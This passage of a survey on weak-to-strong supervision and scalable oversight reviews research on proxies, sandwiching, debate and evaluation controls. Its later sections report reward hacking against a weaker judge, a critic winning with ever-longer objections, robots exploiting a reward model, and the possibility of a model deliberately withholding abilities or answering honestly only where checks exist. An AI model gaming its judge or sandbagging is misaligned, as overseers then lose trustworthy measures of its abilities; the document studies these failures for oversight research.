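This check takes few resources and is a promising way to detect scores that depend on luck or leaked test answers, but it wouldn't detect a shortcut in the data. The shortcut "Choose the most common answer" fits easily into 32 tokens, and a new agent could use it just as successfully on the April study's mathematics task.

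### Controls for selection

The most important control is a set of *untouched datasets*. Researchers should choose the method and its settings before scoring anything on these datasets, then score the chosen method once. If they instead score five equally good finalists and report the best result, it will again be too high, by about 1.2 standard errors on average. The datasets should also come from different sources and be built in different ways, because a shortcut may persist in any data made the same way.

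New models need a separate test. Researchers could first move the method to another model family of about the same size, then to a larger model in the original family, and change the data last. A failure would then point to a particular cause, unlike the failure in the production trial with Claude Sonnet 4.

*Limited scoring* makes a test harder to exploit. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether each new model had beaten the previous best, and the agents did as well as they did with full scores. In the April study, however, limiting submissions prevented invalid methods only when agents were allowed as few as about ten over hundreds of hours. Agents with a looser limit used their submissions more carefully. Having agents submit trained models and keeping the test questions out of their reach is probably more effective.

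A *fixed analysis plan* should state in advance which tasks, models and measures will count, and what result would be a failure. Hu and Tang's study shows why, since they saw signs in exploratory runs that models could steadily deteriorate while their scores appeared to improve, but this did not recur in the experiments they had planned in advance. Chen and colleagues' rule about writing descriptions before training is a partial version of this control, because it fixes what each method was but not which method the researchers will report.

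Finally, researchers should *report failed attempts*, including how many methods they scored and the spread of the scores. Readers could then estimate how much of the winner's lead might be luck. Automated systems can log every attempt, but their final choice can still depend on the test results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) had two such systems choose between candidate methods. When the researchers manipulated the test results, the share of trials in which the system chose the best candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5% for one system and from 82.0% to 31.5% for the other. Someone who saw only the chosen candidate and its score could not tell that the test results had affected the choice.

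## From tasks that can be checked to cases that cannot

Even a method that succeeds on every untouched dataset has been tested only on questions whose answers somebody knew. The extrapolation claim is that it would also work when nobody knows the answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail against taking this on trust. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It criticises a plan to let AI agents take over more and more of the research on making the next generation of AI safe, but the argument applies equally well to a model that learns to judge code from reviewers who can't follow it.

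### The true task and its proxy

Bowkis and colleagues call a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though they can't write down an exact rule for recognising one. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Deciding how much we can learn about a large model from an experiment on a much smaller one is probably one of these.

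Experts can be unreliable without knowing it. In a small exploratory test, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked practitioners to predict the winners of 50 real A/B tests, in which a company tries out two versions of something on its customers. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. These mistakes came to light because the companies had run the tests. The argument concerns tasks for which nothing like that happens:

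1. Developers will want AI systems to do some fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.
2. If they train a system on human approval of its work, it will learn to satisfy the flawed judgement.
3. They can instead train it on a *training proxy*, a related task that people can score, and hope the skill carries over to the *true task*.
4. Nobody can measure directly whether it has carried over, because that would require scoring the true task.
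5. Developers therefore need either a reliable way to predict the transfer or a better way to judge the true task, and they have neither yet.

In one of the paper's examples, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system could learn to predict those results very well even if the tests don't measure honesty.

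Training on a proxy works only if three conditions hold. Suppose reviewers want a model to judge million-line programs, so they train it to judge fifty-line ones. First, models that judge the short programs better must also judge the long ones better. Second, this relationship must still hold after training, when the model is given new kinds of program. Third, the model's skill must also carry over to those new kinds of program.

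Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move from training to deployment than about the connection between the two tasks, partly because developers can keep training a system on deployment data. But further training needs a score, and only the proxy task can be scored. This training could keep the model good at short programs without showing whether skill at short programs still predicts skill at long ones.

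Research on weak-to-strong methods has the same circularity. Researchers use PGR on tasks with known answers as a proxy for how well a method would do on tasks without them. In most sciences, a mistaken inference of this sort eventually leads to a failed prediction, and somebody corrects it. Here, the failed prediction might involve a dangerous system that developers have already deployed.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

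Researchers can respond by collecting a lot of indirect evidence, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that the pieces may not be independent. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but that all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten papers fails.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a method would work in hard alignment cases, and ten studies each triple the odds. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 59,049 to 1. Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the assumption that small models make the same kinds of mistake as people. The assumption has an 80% chance of being true, and if it is false, the studies provide no evidence about hard cases. The probability that the method works is then about 90%, because it is almost 100% if the assumption is true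 and still 50% if it is false. The chance of failure is about one in ten instead of one in 59,000, and another hundred studies of the same kind would barely change it.

The numbers are invented, but the studies of weak-to-strong generalisation do share assumptions. Nearly all the language-model experiments use a small model as the teacher, a student pretrained on human writing, and tasks with trusted answers. Several also use models from the Qwen family. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that many plans for aligning AI look different but depend on heavily correlated assumptions. A small study that drops one shared assumption can therefore provide stronger evidence than several large studies that keep them all.

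A reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the institute's online summary of the paper, compared the problem to pricing complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how risks were correlated from a period in which house prices only rose. Their models were reasonable for that period but disastrously wrong when prices fell. Another reader thought overconfidence was the lesser danger, because people will know that some AI-written research is bad and will discount all of it. Millions of AI-written papers may then persuade them no more than thousands of human-written ones would. That would prevent some false confidence, but people still wouldn't know whether a method works.

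### The case for extrapolating

Burns and colleagues treat their experiment as an unfinished model of the real problem. They propose listing the differences between the two and removing them one by one. Where researchers can't remove a difference, they can vary it and see whether the results change. For instance, if student models recovered equally well from the mistakes of small models, children and untrained adults, the choice of supervisor probably wouldn't matter much. The setup would also change as researchers learned more about how developers will build superhuman models.

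The gap may also be smaller than the word "superhuman" suggests. The plan is to align the first model that can take over alignment research, and Burns and colleagues assume this model will be only moderately superhuman. Their experiments spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, and they expect to have to bridge about four, so the experiments may have been harder than the real problem in this one respect.

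Scientists also judge uncertain evidence all the time. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much experimental work on alignment looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He adds that automating other kinds of research will raise similar evaluation problems, so a lot of effort will go into solving them. But he acknowledges that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the solutions may arrive too late.

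Wen and colleagues propose a way to get from scored tasks to unscored ones. Their agents could search quickly for weak-to-strong methods because each attempt received a PGR. On their view, if such a search found a method that worked in general, solving this one scored problem would let people train models on tasks that nobody can score, including the vaguer parts of alignment research.

Some of the supposedly fuzzy work may also be easier to check than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. A commenter on their summary, who tests AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that engineers can measure which situations their tests have covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in each. This replaces one vague judgement with many specific ones. The commenter concedes that these measurements can't show whether a proxy is relevant.

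### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Burns and colleagues also say that high scores won't be enough and that researchers must learn when and why their methods work, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend more experiments on tasks with known answers.

They disagree about whether having an answer key is just another way tasks differ, like length or difficulty. Researchers can measure how the score changes when they make a task longer or harder, or change the supervisor, but they can't measure the effect of removing the answer key, because without it there is no score. If hard alignment cases are only longer and more difficult than the tested ones, a trend measured over length and difficulty is evidence about them. But perhaps tasks have answer keys because people already have a clear concept of a right answer, and students succeed by finding that concept. In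 that case, testing more tasks with answer keys would not show what happens on tasks without them, however many were tested.

The proposal by Wen and colleagues depends on the agents' methods being general. Agents could show that a method works on a hundred scored tasks, but whether it works on unscored ones would still be in dispute. Wen and colleagues also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. People would then have trouble assessing both a method's results and the reasons for thinking it general.

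Some evidence is still useful even though this circularity rules out direct measurement. A method that kept working through large changes in the supervisor, the task and the training would deserve more trust than one that had passed only yes-or-no tests. How much more depends largely on how likely it is that a method works equally well whether or not a task has an answer key, which the experiments can't settle.

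### Differences that remain

#### People in place of small models

Imitation saliency may make results with small teachers too optimistic, but in other ways small models may make supervision look worse than it would be with people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human and AI judges which of two claims about a little-known technology was true. The judges answered again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the claims.

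The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Most of the weaker models didn't improve as much. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Models that start at 85% have less room to improve, so the comparison isn't quite fair, and 57.6% is still not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. But someone who had tested only small models could have abandoned a technique that helps people. Using models in place of people can therefore bias results in either direction, and the bias is hard to correct for without human experiments.

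#### Open-ended work in place of yes-or-no labels

Someone reviewing a million-line program has to notice what is missing, weigh one weakness against another and decide what the user would have wanted. Burns and colleagues include among their next steps for research more complicated tasks in which models produce the work themselves.

Such work is hard to score even when experts are available. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with relevant graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. With so little agreement, it isn't clear what a strong ceiling would be, and a student's PGR could depend on which expert marked the test. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, but this was measured on only ten pairs of reports, and agreeing with experts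 doesn't make a judgement correct.

AI judges also have consistent weaknesses. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws. They also favoured detailed, conventional-looking designs, even when the flaw was in the detail or the convention. Real proposals have several interacting flaws and no flawless copy to compare with, so the paper describes its accuracy figures as optimistic.

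#### Training against the learned judge

A student that judges safety well on ordinary work may fail when another model is trained to earn its approval. The student that followed comments would fail this way. Burns and colleagues suggested using such training to test students with a high PGR.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the problem in statistical terms. A reward model learns from one distribution of responses, *P*₀. Training against it produces a new distribution, which may be full of responses that were rare or absent in *P*₀. The reward model's accuracy on *P*₀ does not guarantee accuracy on those responses, and training favours the ones it overrates.

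Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition mathematics problems, with rewards from a fixed, weaker model acting as judge. They used the correct answers only to monitor training. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether a solution was right.

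They then had the model in training also play a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The table gives each model's highest accuracy on problems held out from training.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

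Kenton and colleagues say the critic recovered 45% of the gap, measured from the score reached with the judge alone. PGR is usually measured from the judge's own accuracy, which was 66.7%. On that basis, the figures would be 56% without the critic and 76% with it. All these figures use peak accuracy, which nobody can identify without correct answers. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, so the choice of when to stop training mattered much less.

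The critic also needed a limit on the length of its objections. Without one, it wrote longer and longer objections, which persuaded the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem. A supervisor could notice this without knowing the correct answers, but might miss a subtler trick. The judge in these experiments was a weaker model. A strong student trained on weak labels might take longer to be fooled, and researchers could test this by using one as the judge.

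Exploitation can occur even when overall results improve. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained against a visual reward model completed their tasks more often but acted on the wrong object more often. The reward model's strong overall scores had hidden this weakness. Help for the judge may also become less effective as the gap between the judge and the supervised system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments with four oversight games, in which every method of supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

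#### A model with a reason to withhold what it knows

Burns and colleagues assume that a pretrained model is knowledgeable but has no long-term goals, so it has no reason to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues also leave out deliberate sabotage, to show that things could go wrong without it.

If a model instead benefits from hiding an ability or telling its supervisors what they want to hear, a low score no longer shows that it lacks the ability. A high score is also less informative, because a capable model might detect which questions have answers people can check, answer those honestly and treat the others differently. A weak-to-strong method could then pass every possible test and fail only in hard alignment cases.

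The students in existing experiments are mostly pretrained models with no known reason to behave like this, so the results are little help here. Researchers could train a model to withhold an ability it has been shown to have, then test whether weak labels bring it out. Failure would count heavily against the method, but success would be weaker evidence in its favour. A habit that researchers have just trained into a model may be easier to overcome than one that serves a purpose of the model's own.

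### Substitutes for the missing answers

Researchers can still find evidence that comes closer to the hard cases than an ordinary benchmark does. The approaches below can show that a method fails, but they cannot establish that it works where no one can check, because each depends at some point on answers that someone eventually has.

#### Experts who grade what non-experts supervised

In a *sandwiching* experiment, non-experts supervise a model that can do something they can't, and experts assess the result. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups, or at least the experts can reliably judge its work and the non-experts can't. The experts take no part in the supervision, just as the student in a weak-to-strong experiment isn't trained on ground truth.

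In an early sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Their reanalysis suggests that some of the gain may have come simply from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

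Deferring to a model can work well even for people who have no ability to judge its answers. Suppose people know the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guess the rest, for a score of 55%. The model gets 75% right, both on the questions people know and on those they don't. People who defer to it whenever they don't know the answer will score 85%, higher than they or the model would score alone. If the model improves to 99%, the team scores 99.4%, and its lead over the model shrinks from 10 points to 0.4. A sandwiching experiment therefore needs to compare supervision with simple deference.

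Recchia and colleagues ran new studies with questions chosen to be hard for the participants. Showing participants the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In another study, people searched online to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, extended sandwiching to longer work. Their system breaks the design of a website into small choices, asks the user about each one and writes a detailed specification. Their score was the share of requirements met from a specification based on a real website. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 0.36 after ordinary conversation to 0.55, which is the paper's headline gain of 54%. But a standard coding tool that asked no questions scored 0.46, so the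 gain over that tool was 19%. In the main comparison, one language model played the user and another did the grading, so the result is weaker evidence about human non-experts than the design suggests.

These studies tested ways of helping people to judge. To test weak-to-strong training, researchers could train a strong student on non-experts' labels and have experts grade it. If the student did no better than the non-experts, there would be little reason to expect better results where no experts exist. If it did do better, it would have learned a concept that at least some people understand, and there may be no such concept to learn in a hard alignment case.

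#### Questions settled after the training cut-off

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's pretraining data ended, which reduces pretraining leakage. Researchers could train copies of the model on different proxies, then see which training helped most with these problems. Older models would be useful for this because more problems have been solved since their cut-off.

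Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Given four options, GPT-5.4 picked the approach behind a later advance 79.2% of the time. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49.1% of the time, less than the 57.0% it would have scored by always answering "no". The multiple-choice question is easier than it seems because it reveals that the advance happened. The good score on the first task did not carry over to the second, although the two look closely related, and a training proxy could fail in the same way.

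Other forecasting tasks give better results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system based on GPT-4.1 predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks and was right 63.6% of the time. An experiment on weak supervision could start from a task like this, with labels from people who often guess wrong.

*ForeSci* (2026) gives models only the literature available at a certain date, asks them to make research decisions and compares these with later publications. Those publications show what researchers did, which may not be what they should have done. Even if later publications always showed the right decision, the test would include only questions that people managed to settle. A proxy that fails on these questions is probably a bad one, but success on them doesn't show that it would work on questions that stay open because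 nobody knows how to judge an answer.

#### Training that describes the judge

Evaluation-conditioned training tries to extend to cases that cannot be checked by describing a better judge than any the model met in training. In the arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues, the judges' suggestibility ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training, and the final prompt described a judge with zero suggestibility. Average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% after ordinary training. The model also accepted fewer wrong answers as the described judge became stricter, and this trend continued beyond the training range.

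A trend like this is the sort of evidence Burns and colleagues hope to extend to superhuman models. Researchers could test the trend further by training on labels from children and untrained adults, describing an expert in the final prompt, and having real experts grade the answers. If performance stopped improving before the described judge reached expert level, nobody should rely on a description of a judge better than any human. If it kept improving, the step from an expert to a judge better than any human would still be untested. The model might predict what an expert would approve much more accurately than what a perfect judge would.

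#### Prediction from theory or from inside the model

A good enough theory of generalisation would make it unnecessary to score the true task, but the present theories mostly require information that supervisors wouldn't have. Yao and colleagues proved bounds that depend on how often the teacher is wrong on new cases and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and measuring either requires correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* predicted students' gains using a measure of similar errors, which also requires correct labels.

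Some methods estimate accuracy without labels, for instance from a model's confidence or how well several predictions agree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that most of these methods rely only on evidence from the model under test, which becomes less reliable as the data move away from the training data. The paper adds a second, more broadly trained model. To use this approach in a hard alignment case, someone would have to know that the second model was reliable there too.

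Looking inside the model is more promising for finding failures. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that researchers might predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar data from the kinds of change it is insensitive to, though it says detecting generalisation failures remains a significant challenge. If researchers find that a student's verdicts on million-line programs depend on an internal feature for good comments, they can alter the feature, watch the verdicts change and reject the claim that the student has learned the concept of safety, all without knowing whether any of the programs is safe.

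The concept claim is much harder to confirm in this way. Researchers would have to identify an internal feature as "safe" in the intended sense, normally by checking that it is active on safe programs and inactive on dangerous ones. They can run this check only on programs whose safety they already know, and a feature for "looks safe to an expert reviewer" could also pass it.
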